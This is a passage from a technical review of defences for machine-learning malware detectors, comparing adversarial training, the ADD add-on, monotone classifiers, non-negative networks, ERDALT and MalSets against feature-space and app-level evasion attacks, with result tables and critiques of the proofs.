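In the problem-space track, a similar search edited the apps themselves, for example by adding permissions or renaming components, and again could change at most 100 features. It had access to the detector's score but not to its features. The organisers' software first tested each edit on the app and discarded any that damaged the app or caused an error. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues take this as ensuring that the altered apps work, but Scano and colleagues showed for other attacks that an app can build without errors and still not run properly.

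The table shows the percentage of malware that each detector caught:

| Detector | No attack | Vectors, 25 changes | Vectors, 50 changes | Vectors, 100 changes | Apps, 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3 | 43.3 | 33.8 | 19.9 | 77.7 |
| Sec-SVM | 75.4 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 5.4 | 11.7 |
| SVM-CB | 75.4 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| C-PCT | 59.6 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 35.8 |
| DREBIN | 77.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.8 |

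SVM-CB is a version of DREBIN that limits the weights of features whose usefulness changes over time. C-PCT is a neural network trained on apps in date order and trained to reproduce the correct outputs of its earlier versions. Neither was designed to resist evasion. DeepTrust was not an official entry in the problem-space track, and its score there comes from its own developers.

Every detector caught more malware when the attacker had to alter apps than when the attacker could change 100 features directly. We would expect this from Pierazzi and colleagues' theorem, but the comparison isn't a clean test of the theorem because the attacker who had to alter apps also knew less.

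The detectors rank in the same order in both tracks except for C-PCT, which is fourth of five against 100 vector changes but second against altered apps, where it was the best official entry. Four of the six pairs of official entries rank in the same order in both tracks. Someone who chose a detector by its feature-space score would have picked Sec-SVM over C-PCT and caught a third as much malware in altered apps as with C-PCT.

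No single flip budget matches the app attack's damage across models. The app attack did about as much damage to Sec-SVM as 25 to 50 vector changes, but it did far less damage to C-PCT than 25 changes. The available edits may be unable to change the features that C-PCT relies on, but the results don't show which features those are.

### How DeepTrust works

DeepTrust combines two neural networks. The stronger one, f₁, was trained on vectors with up to 100 changed features. These features were chosen by gradient size, subject to rules about which ones the attacker may remove. Each training label for f₁ was an equal mix of the true label and a random forest's score. The weaker network, f₂, was trained on vectors with up to 75 changed features and raises fewer false alarms.

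The system flags an app if f₁ gives it a score of at least 0.78. Otherwise it runs f₂ and flags the app if that score is at least 0.5. If f₂ scores the app below 0.5, a third model trained on harmless apps determines whether the system accepts that result or uses f₁ again, now with a threshold of 0.5.

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues argue that the attacker has to fool several networks with different internal representations and can't tell which one produced the score. In a version without the third model, the system flags an app exactly when at least one network gives it a score of 0.5 or more. An ensemble that averages the scores flags fewer apps, because a very low score from one network can outweigh a high score from the other.

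In the paper's own comparison, with 25 changes allowed, one sequence caught 40.1 percent of malware, its adversarially trained member alone caught 31.4 percent, and the averaging ensemble caught 21.3 percent. Their false alarm rates were 1.7, 1.1 and 0.5 percent respectively, so some of the gain comes from flagging more apps of every kind.

Most of DeepTrust's robustness to small changes comes from training on vectors. By itself, f₁ caught 47.0 percent of malware at 25 changes, more than the full system, but it flagged 1.7 percent of harmless apps and so would not have qualified. At 100 changes, the full system caught 19.9 percent and f₁ caught 12.4 percent.

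DeepTrust missed only eight more of the 1,250 malicious apps when they were altered than when they were not. This is the competition's best result in favour of vector training, but Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues didn't test f₁ alone on altered apps, so we don't know how much of the result is due to training. They also tested only one real attack, which used the system's score to guide its search for an app that evades detection. If the score jumps between networks, such a search can fail even when an evading app exists. The defence PAD-SMA looked just as strong until Jafari and Shameli-Sendi used an attack that took both of PAD-SMA's networks into account.

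### ADD and the features that attacks can reach

Real attacks change only some features, and a defender can exploit this directly. *Defending against Adversarial Malware Attacks on ML-based Android Malware Detection Systems* (He, Cavallaro and Ji, 2025) presents ADD, which is added to an existing detector and re-examines only the apps that detector has classified as benign.

ADD first finds which features an attacker can change. It applies each edit from a list of feasible ones to two almost empty apps and records which features change. For a DREBIN detector with 10,000 features, only 226 changed. These are what He and colleagues call perturbable features, and they call the other 9,774 imperturbable.

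An attack picks the perturbable features that lower the score most, without regard to whether they suit the rest of the app. A music player that suddenly asks for the camera and the user's location is an example. ADD measures this mismatch. Two neural networks, E_P and E_I, map the perturbable part x_P and the imperturbable part x_I of a vector to lists of 32 numbers, and the incompatibility score is the distance between them:

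D(x) = ‖E_P(x_P) − E_I(x_I)‖₂

Training lowers this score for harmless apps and pushes ordinary malware above them and altered malware higher still. If b is a harmless app, m a malicious one and p an altered one, the loss adds up the averages of

D(b), max(0, D(b) − D(m) + 1) and max(0, D(m) − D(p) + 1)

The paper prints the last term with D(m) and D(p) exchanged, which would reverse the stated aim and is presumably a slip.

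The altered malware used in training exists only as feature vectors, which ADD makes by changing perturbable features at random until the detector outputs "benign". Then He and colleagues chose the threshold for D so that ADD would flag a fixed share, such as 5 or 1 percent, of the harmless apps that the detector had passed.

ADD was tested against three attacks that alter real apps. For one of them, AdvDroidZero, the table shows the percentage of successful evasions that each defence stopped. The detectors were trained on older apps than those in the test.

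| Detector | ADD, 5% false alarms | ADD, 1% false alarms | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 94.3 | 80.5 | 26.3 |
| DREBIN with a neural network | 94.8 | 63.7 | 46.5 |
| APIGraph | 92.4 | 59.7 | 21.1 |
| MaMaDroid | 94.8 | 83.8 | 1.6 |

For MaMaDroid, whose numerical features can't easily be divided into the two groups, He and colleagues used an ADD model built for DREBIN. Adversarial training used the same kind of randomly altered vectors as ADD and did much worse. The vectors evidently contained enough information to stop most real attacks, but only when the defence checked how the two groups of features fit together. Random changes are also poorly suited to adversarial training, which normally searches for worst-case changes.

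The 5 percent setting is lenient, because the competition disqualified any detector that flagged more than 1 percent of harmless apps. ADD also had an advantage in this test, because He and colleagues took their list of feasible edits from the work on AdvDroidZero, so the 226 features match what that attack can do. Almost empty apps contain few features to hide, so the procedure would mostly miss features an attacker can remove. DroidBreaker, which also hides features, would be a harder test.

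An attacker who knows about ADD can try to keep the mismatch small. In tests by He and colleagues, one attacker saw the combined output of the detector and ADD, and another created ten versions of each app and submitted the one with the lowest incompatibility score. Across the detectors, these attacks succeeded in 0 to 15 percent of cases at the 5 percent setting. Both attackers were limited to ten queries per attempt, and neither searched for features that would directly lower D.

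At the 5 percent setting, ADD also stopped at least 96 percent of the altered apps whose changes had reduced the number of alarms from commercial scanners. For malware from 2022, several years newer than the training data, it stopped only 76 to 79 percent at the 5 percent setting and 44 to 60 percent at the 1 percent setting.

Perturbable features resemble the complement of conserved features, which are the ones the malware needs to do its job. However, the list of imperturbable features depends on which edits attackers currently know, so a new tool can make it out of date. Some of the evasions that ADD stopped may also have been harmless already, since many of AdvDroidZero's altered apps failed the tests by Scano and colleagues.

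### When feature-space results carry over

A good feature-space result predicts resistance to working attacks only if the test allows the removals that real attackers can make, sets a budget as large as the changes that real edits cause, and uses a strong search. In the malware experiment by Dyrmishi and colleagues, at least the budget was too small. The original retraining of SL2013 partly used changes that would have broken the malware. Holding conserved features fixed when retraining SL2013 helped, even without an exact description of the remaining rules.

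A poor feature-space result is less informative. C-PCT caught almost no malware after 100 changes to the feature vectors, but it caught more than a third of the malware in altered apps. Detectors therefore should not be ranked for practical use by their feature-space scores alone. The result on altered apps doesn't show that C-PCT is secure, because a better-informed attacker might find edits that the competition's attack lacked.

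In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) varied the data, features, classifier and training settings of Android malware detectors together. Training on realistic examples, made by altering real apps, helped preserve accuracy on unaltered apps but made detectors more robust only under some conditions. Adversarial training worked better with short, dense feature vectors than with long, sparse ones, provided that the model and the attack suited each other. The benefit also depended on the type of classifier, since a linear one may lose earlier corrections when it adjusts to new attacks.

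They also found that adding more adversarial examples can improve robustness, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues concluded that examples which don't help in small numbers never will. Dyrmishi and colleagues' conclusion fits the detectors they tested but is too broad as a general rule. A defender who sees no benefit from training on feature vectors should first check whether the training attack changes the right features by a realistic amount. The defender should then test the retrained detector against more than one attack on real objects, because the PDF detectors hardened against EvadeML alone were fragile against other attacks.

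## What immunity to additions costs

Adversarial training makes evasion harder but rarely rules it out. A monotone classifier does rule it out if the attacker can only add features, because its malice score never falls when a program gains a feature. However, such a classifier can't treat any feature as a sign that a program is harmless.

### The guarantee and its price

For two binary vectors, write x ≤ x′ if x′ has a 1 wherever x has one. A classifier f is monotone if x ≤ x′ always implies f(x) ≤ f(x′). Suppose f flags the malware x because f(x) is above the threshold t. The proof that additions can't help takes two lines:

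1. An attacker who only adds features can reach only vectors x′ with x ≤ x′.
2. Therefore f(x′) ≥ f(x) > t, so f flags x′ as well.

The number of added features plays no part in the argument, whereas a randomized-smoothing certificate covers only a limited number.

A linear detector is monotone if none of its weights is negative. The table shows what happens when we set the three negative weights of the seven-feature detector to zero:

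| App | Features | Original score | Score without negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 1, 2, 3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| The same malware after the best additions | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Simpler malware | 1, 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| The simpler malware with library and widget | 1, 3, 4, 5 | −0.7 | 1.8 |
| Harmless messaging app | 1, 4, 5, 7 | −0.9 | 1.6 |
| Malware with features 1 and 2 cleared | 3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

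Additions no longer lower any score, so the simpler malware can't evade the detector by adding features. But the messaging app, which needs the SMS permission and downloads content, now causes a false alarm because its advertising library and widget no longer outweigh those two features. Malware that can work without features 1 and 2 can still evade the detector by clearing them.

The defender can remove the false alarm by changing the bias from −1.2 to −2.9. The messaging app then scores −0.1, and the detector still flags both malware samples. However, it now misses malware that has only features 2 and 3, because that malware's score falls from 1.3 to −0.4.

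Changing the threshold cannot resolve every conflict. Suppose a harmless app has features 1, 3, 4 and 5. The original detector classifies both this app and the simpler malware correctly, but an attacker can give the malware the same vector as the app by adding features 4 and 5. Any detector that uses these seven features and resists all additions must therefore either flag the harmless app or miss the malware.

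### Choosing features that only grow

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, measured the loss in performance on 1.1 million Windows programs scanned between 2011 and 2014. They first sorted the features by how easily an attacker could set or clear them. A monotone classifier can safely use a feature that is hard to change, or one that is easy to set but hard to clear. It can also use a feature that is easy to clear but hard to set if the researcher reverses the feature's meaning. They dropped features that attackers can easily change in both directions, such as the network addresses a program contacts.

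For example, an attacker can easily remove a digital signature from a program, but would struggle to get a trusted company to sign malware. The reversed feature is therefore 1 if a particular trusted company has *not* signed the program. A monotone classifier can then make some use of evidence that a program is harmless, provided that attackers can't fake it.

Incer and colleagues had to merge other features. An attacker can easily switch a program between loading a library at the start and loading it while running, so they used one feature for both. They also replaced the separate features for different packers, tools that hide a program's contents, with a single feature for any packer. In all, they kept 8 of 13 feature categories and about 100,000 of 200,000 features.

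They trained gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and constrained them to be monotone. For each of five dates, they trained on scans from before it and tested on the 40,000 scans that followed. The monotone classifier caught an average of 61.9 percent of malware with 1.0 percent false alarms. An ordinary classifier with all the features caught 74.6 percent with 0.9 percent false alarms. The gap in detection ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points across the five dates.

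Incer and colleagues call the average gap of about 13 points the "cost of security". The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the monotone constraint from the effect of dropping half the features, because the ordinary classifier had neither restriction.

The guarantee also depends on their judgement of what attackers can change. Many of the features, including the files a program opens and the processes it starts, come from running it in a sandbox. Gimenez and colleagues point out that malware can check whether it is running in a monitored environment. If it detects monitoring and does nothing suspicious, many of these features change from 1 to 0 at once, and the proof no longer applies.

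### Non-negative weights

*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) keeps all the features and constrains only the weights, setting any negative weight to zero after each training step. This works better than clipping a finished detector, the way we clipped the seven-feature example, because the other weights and the bias can adjust during training. Features typical of harmless files still affect where training places the threshold, but they don't affect a new file's score.

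They tested two malware detectors on 80,000 files. One is a linear model whose binary features record whether a file contains particular sequences of six bytes. The other, MalConv, is a neural network that reads the raw bytes. They also trained linear spam filters on two email collections, with one binary feature for each of the 10,000 most common words. The attacker knew each model and could only add content. The table shows percentages for the ordinary model, followed by the non-negative one:

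| Model | Accuracy | Malware or spam caught | Evasion by additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte sequences | 95.5 → 91.1 | 98.7 → 88.5 | 100 → 0 |
| MalConv | 94.1 → 89.4 | 97.2 → 88.8 | 95.4 → 0.6 |
| Spam, 2006 | 96.5 → 82.6 | 99.3 → 82.0 | 100 → 0 |
| Spam, 2007 | 99.7 → 93.6 | 99.9 → 94.0 | 100 → 0 |

Adding 41 byte sequences was enough for every malicious file in the test to evade the ordinary linear models, and adding seven words was enough for every spam message from 2006. The constraint stopped all these attacks, but it raised the share of unaltered malware that the detectors missed by about 8 to 10 percentage points.

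Fleshman and colleagues consider this kind of error acceptable for malware, because a low false alarm rate usually matters more in security products than catching every threat. The argument is weaker for the 2006 spam filter, because its precision (the share of flagged messages that really were spam) also fell, from 97.4 to 91.2 percent.

A few files still evaded the constrained MalConv. The model fills unused space at the end of each file with a special padding value, which it had learned to treat as slightly malicious, probably because malware files were shorter on average. Adding content replaced some of the padding and lowered the score. Random bytes had the same effect, so the added content didn't need to be chosen carefully.

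*Mal2GCN* (2021) reports that other researchers evaded the constrained MalConv by appending content. It also describes a more general problem. MalConv first converts each byte into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Replacing one byte value with another can raise some of these numbers and lower others, so the model isn't monotone even if all its weights are non-negative. The two-line proof applies only if adding content to a file never lowers any of the model's inputs, a condition that binary presence features can meet but MalConv's embeddings don't.

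### Using two classifiers together

A defender can use a monotone classifier alongside an ordinary one instead of replacing it. Incer and colleagues also tested a combination that flags a program if either classifier does. It caught about 73 percent of malware with roughly 1 percent false alarms, nearly as much as the ordinary classifier alone. The monotone classifier caught 56 percent, and adding content to those programs can't make the combination miss them. An attacker could still disguise the other 17 percent, which only the ordinary classifier caught.

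To keep the combined false alarm rate near 1 percent, both classifiers had to use stricter thresholds than they would alone. This is why the guaranteed share was 56 percent, compared with about 62 percent for the monotone classifier by itself on the same test date.

Microsoft adopted a similar arrangement in its Defender antivirus service. It deployed its first monotone models in late 2018, after reading the work by Incer and colleagues, and runs them alongside ordinary models because monotone models detect less malware overall. The company says that each month, on about 200,000 devices, one of the monotone models blocks malware that no other model catches. This is good evidence that the models are useful in practice, though it doesn't show how many detections involved deliberate evasion.

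Microsoft's models don't use digital signatures, whereas Incer and colleagues treat the lack of a trusted signature as evidence that a program is malicious. Microsoft reports that malware authors often impersonate registered businesses to get valid certificates. Incer and colleagues reduce this risk by trusting only well-known companies that had signed at least 100 harmless programs and no malware in their data. Their guarantee would still fail if an attacker stole one of these companies' signing keys.

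### Must a robust detector be monotone?

Attackers can do more than add features, so Gimenez and colleagues define an order on programs instead of vectors. For a set M of changes available to the attacker, P ≤_M P′ means that the attacker can turn program P into program P′. With the feature extractor φ, the detector's score f and a threshold τ, they call a detector robust if

P ≤_M P′ and f(φ(P)) ≥ τ together imply f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ

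In other words, no available change turns a "malicious" decision into a "benign" one.

Their first proposition extends the two-line proof. If no available change lowers any feature and f is monotone, the detector is robust. The condition on the features is essential. A histogram that records the proportion of each byte value doesn't satisfy it, because an attacker who only adds bytes to a file can still lower many of the proportions.

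The second proposition concerns the converse. It states that for every robust detector there are functions g and h such that

f ∘ φ = (f ∘ h) ∘ (g ∘ φ)

and f ∘ h is monotone. The symbol ∘ means that one function is applied to the output of another. Here g converts the extracted features into new ones, and the monotone function f ∘ h classifies them. Herzog and colleagues cite this work for the claim that monotonicity is both sufficient and necessary for robustness to additions.

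The proof has a gap because it assumes that additions never lower a robust detector's score. The definition of robustness requires only that additions never cause a flagged program to be classified as benign. For example, a detector with two features, A and B, and a threshold of 0 could give a score of 3 to programs with only A, 1 to programs with both, and −1 to all others. This detector is robust because no addition moves a flagged program below the threshold, but adding B to a program with only A lowers its score from 3 to 1.

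If the decision is 1 for "malicious" and 0 for "benign", the definition requires exactly that the attacker's changes never lower the decision. The decision must therefore be monotonic, but the score it is based on need not be.

The proposition is also weaker than it seems, because the decomposition exists even for detectors that aren't robust. Let g be the detector's own score, and let h(s) be any feature vector with score s. Then f(h(s)) = s, which is monotone. This works even for the original seven-feature detector, which an attacker can evade through additions. A detector is robust if the attacker can't lower the new features that g produces. The proposition gives no method for finding features that have this property and still distinguish malware from harmless programs.

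### ERDALT

Gimenez and colleagues try to learn such features from examples of attacks. Their detector, ERDALT, has a linear layer L followed by a monotone neural network. Suppose the attacker can replace the Windows function CreateFile with an equivalent, CreateFileEx. If the features count the calls to each function, one replacement changes the two counts by (−1, +1). A monotone classifier that used the counts separately could lose evidence of malice. If L adds the two counts, the total stays the same, so the replacement doesn't help the attacker.

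During training, ERDALT sees altered programs along with their originals. For each available change T, it calculates the difference δ = φ(T(P)) − φ(P), and a penalty pushes L towards outputs that are never negative on these differences. If the attacker makes n changes in a row, the linear layer's output changes by

L(φ(P′)) − L(φ(P)) = L(δ₁) + … + L(δₙ) ≥ 0

The monotone network's score therefore can't fall. This guarantee holds only if the set of possible differences is finite, training covers the whole set, and L satisfies the condition for each difference. Gimenez and colleagues don't claim that these conditions hold in practice, and they describe ERDALT as only empirically robust.

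The method suits counts better than binary features. If a program calls both functions and the attacker replaces every CreateFile call, the two bits change from (1, 1) to (0, 1), and their sum falls from 2 to 1. Because the attacker can also add CreateFile to a program that lacks it, that feature's weight in L has to be zero to meet the condition. Incer and colleagues avoid this loss with a single bit that is 1 if either version of an import is present. That bit stays at 1 after the replacement, but defining it requires knowing in advance which features are interchangeable.

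Gimenez and colleagues tested their detectors with eight black-box attacks on 200 malware samples. The table shows how many samples resisted every attack and each detector's AUC, which is the probability that it scores a random malware sample higher than a random harmless program. Most rows use EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features for Windows programs. The last two rows use 40 features that the team chose because they are hard for an attacker to lower.

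| Detector | AUC (%) | Resisted all attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 91.6 | 82.0 |
| Monotone network only | 87.4 | 71.5 |
| Linear layer only | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| ERDALT | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | 85.5 | 100 |
| Random forest, features that attacks never lowered | 95.2 | 100 |
| Monotone network, 40 chosen features | 69.0 | 100 |
| Random forest, 40 chosen features | 94.6 | 98.5 |

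Making the network monotone without changing the features left it less robust than the ordinary network, probably because attackers can lower many EMBER features. ERDALT did much better on both measures, but a simpler method did better still. It dropped every feature the example attacks had lowered and trained an ordinary random forest on the rest.

The random forest isn't monotone, so its perfect result doesn't guarantee protection against other attacks. ERDALT's result doesn't either. The defences learned from 1,033 altered programs, and a new kind of attack could lower features that were never lowered in these examples. The AUC also doesn't show the full loss in performance, because it averages over all thresholds, whereas a working malware detector has to keep false alarms very low.

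### MalSets

Herzog and colleagues designed MalSets, a monotone detector for Android malware, to lose less accuracy than earlier monotone detectors. MalSets starts from the text of each feature, such as the name of a permission, instead of a position in a fixed list. A general-purpose language model converts the text into 3,072 numbers, and a small neural network reduces these to a list v(s) of 200 numbers for each feature s. For an app with the feature set S, MalSets keeps the largest value in each of the 200 positions:

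r_j(S) = max over s in S of v_j(s)

This step is called max pooling. The score is then a weighted sum with no negative weights:

f(S) = Σ_j w_j · r_j(S) + b, with every w_j ≥ 0

If the attacker adds a set of features A, the largest value in each position either stays the same or rises, so

r_j(S ∪ A) = max(r_j(S), r_j(A)) ≥ r_j(S)

and the score can't fall. Only the weights in the last step, which Herzog and colleagues call the monotone head, need a constraint. The network that produces v(s) can have negative weights, because adding one feature doesn't change the values calculated for another.

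Max pooling also reduces false alarms caused by many small values adding up. Suppose one position measures suspicious messaging, and the SMS permission has a value of 0.9 there. A harmless app might have ten features with a value of 0.1 each. If the detector added the values, the harmless app would reach 1.0 and look more suspicious than an app with the SMS permission. With max pooling, it reaches only 0.1.

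Because MalSets works from text, it can use features that first appear after training, which a conventional detector ignores. In the Android data that Herzog and colleagues used, 85 percent of the distinct feature strings in the test period were absent from the training year. A list of the 10,000 most useful features covered only about 27 percent of a typical app's strings.

A larger vocabulary also reduces unavoidable conflicts, in which a harmless app has every recorded feature of a malware sample, because recording more of the malware's features makes such a match less likely. According to Herzog and colleagues, these conflicts affect 32 percent of malware when the vocabulary has 10,000 features, 14 percent when it has 100,000 and 3 percent when it is open.

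### What MalSets gives up

The test used Hypercube, a collection of 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malicious. Herzog and colleagues trained each detector on the apps from 2021, updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and reported results for the last 30 months. The attacks added up to 100 pieces of harmless apps to each malware sample, using records of how each piece changes the features. The table compares ordinary and monotone versions of four designs by their F1 scores on unaltered apps:

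| Design | Ordinary | Monotone | Loss in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear detector | 30.5 | 23.6 | 6.9 | 22.8% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 14.2 | 37.2% |
| Neural network by Grosse and colleagues | 37.5 | 13.1 | 24.4 | 64.9% |
| Max pooling with open vocabulary | 48.1 | 38.4 (MalSets) | 9.7 | 20.2% |

The strongest attack succeeded 96.5 percent of the time against the ordinary version of MalSets and 100 percent of the time against the other three ordinary detectors. It never succeeded against any monotone version. This follows from the proof, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software works as intended. The attack still succeeded every time against the older neural network when only its last layer was non-negative, because additions could lower the values that reached that layer.

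MalSets is well ahead of the best earlier monotone detector, the gradient-boosted trees based on the design by Incer and colleagues, but its F1 score of 38.4 is still low. The claim that MalSets loses the least performance holds only for relative loss, since the linear detector loses fewer points.

Neither max pooling nor the open vocabulary explains the whole lead. When Herzog and colleagues replaced max pooling with addition, the F1 score fell only to 36.3, and no attack succeeded. That version is in effect a linear detector with one non-negative weight for each feature string, yet it scored far above the monotone linear detector in the table. The wider vocabulary and the different training method probably account for much of the difference. With a fixed list of 100,000 features and no text encoder, a monotone detector with max pooling scored 40.5, slightly more than MalSets, while the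 trees scored 28.2 with the same list. The open vocabulary's main advantage over this list was that the detector's confidence better indicated which decisions were likely to be wrong.

Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how often attackers alter their apps and whether analysts see the altered apps. When the strongest attack altered the detected malware and none of the altered apps entered the training data, the ordinary version's F1 score fell from 48.1 to 2.3. When the attacker altered all the malware but analysts could label some of it each month, the score fell only to 36.7 with retraining. If the attacker also tried to keep the altered apps away from the analysts, it fell to 30.3. MalSets stayed at 38.4 throughout. A defender who retrains quickly and faces few such attacks may therefore do better with the ordinary version.

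All these results come from one dataset, and Herzog and colleagues leave the removal of malicious features out of scope. They say that monotonicity makes MalSets robust to the removal of *benign* features, but this doesn't follow. If adding a feature can never lower the score, removing one can never raise it but may lower it. The score stays the same only if the removed feature didn't supply the largest value in any position with a positive weight.

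Max pooling could make some removals more damaging. If one feature supplies the largest value in many positions, hiding it lowers each of those positions to its next-largest value. Sec-SVM spreads its weights over many features to avoid this dependence on a single feature, but its ordinary weights leave it vulnerable to additions. Herzog and colleagues didn't test MalSets against an attacker who can hide network addresses or function calls, which attackers have done in rebuilt Android apps.
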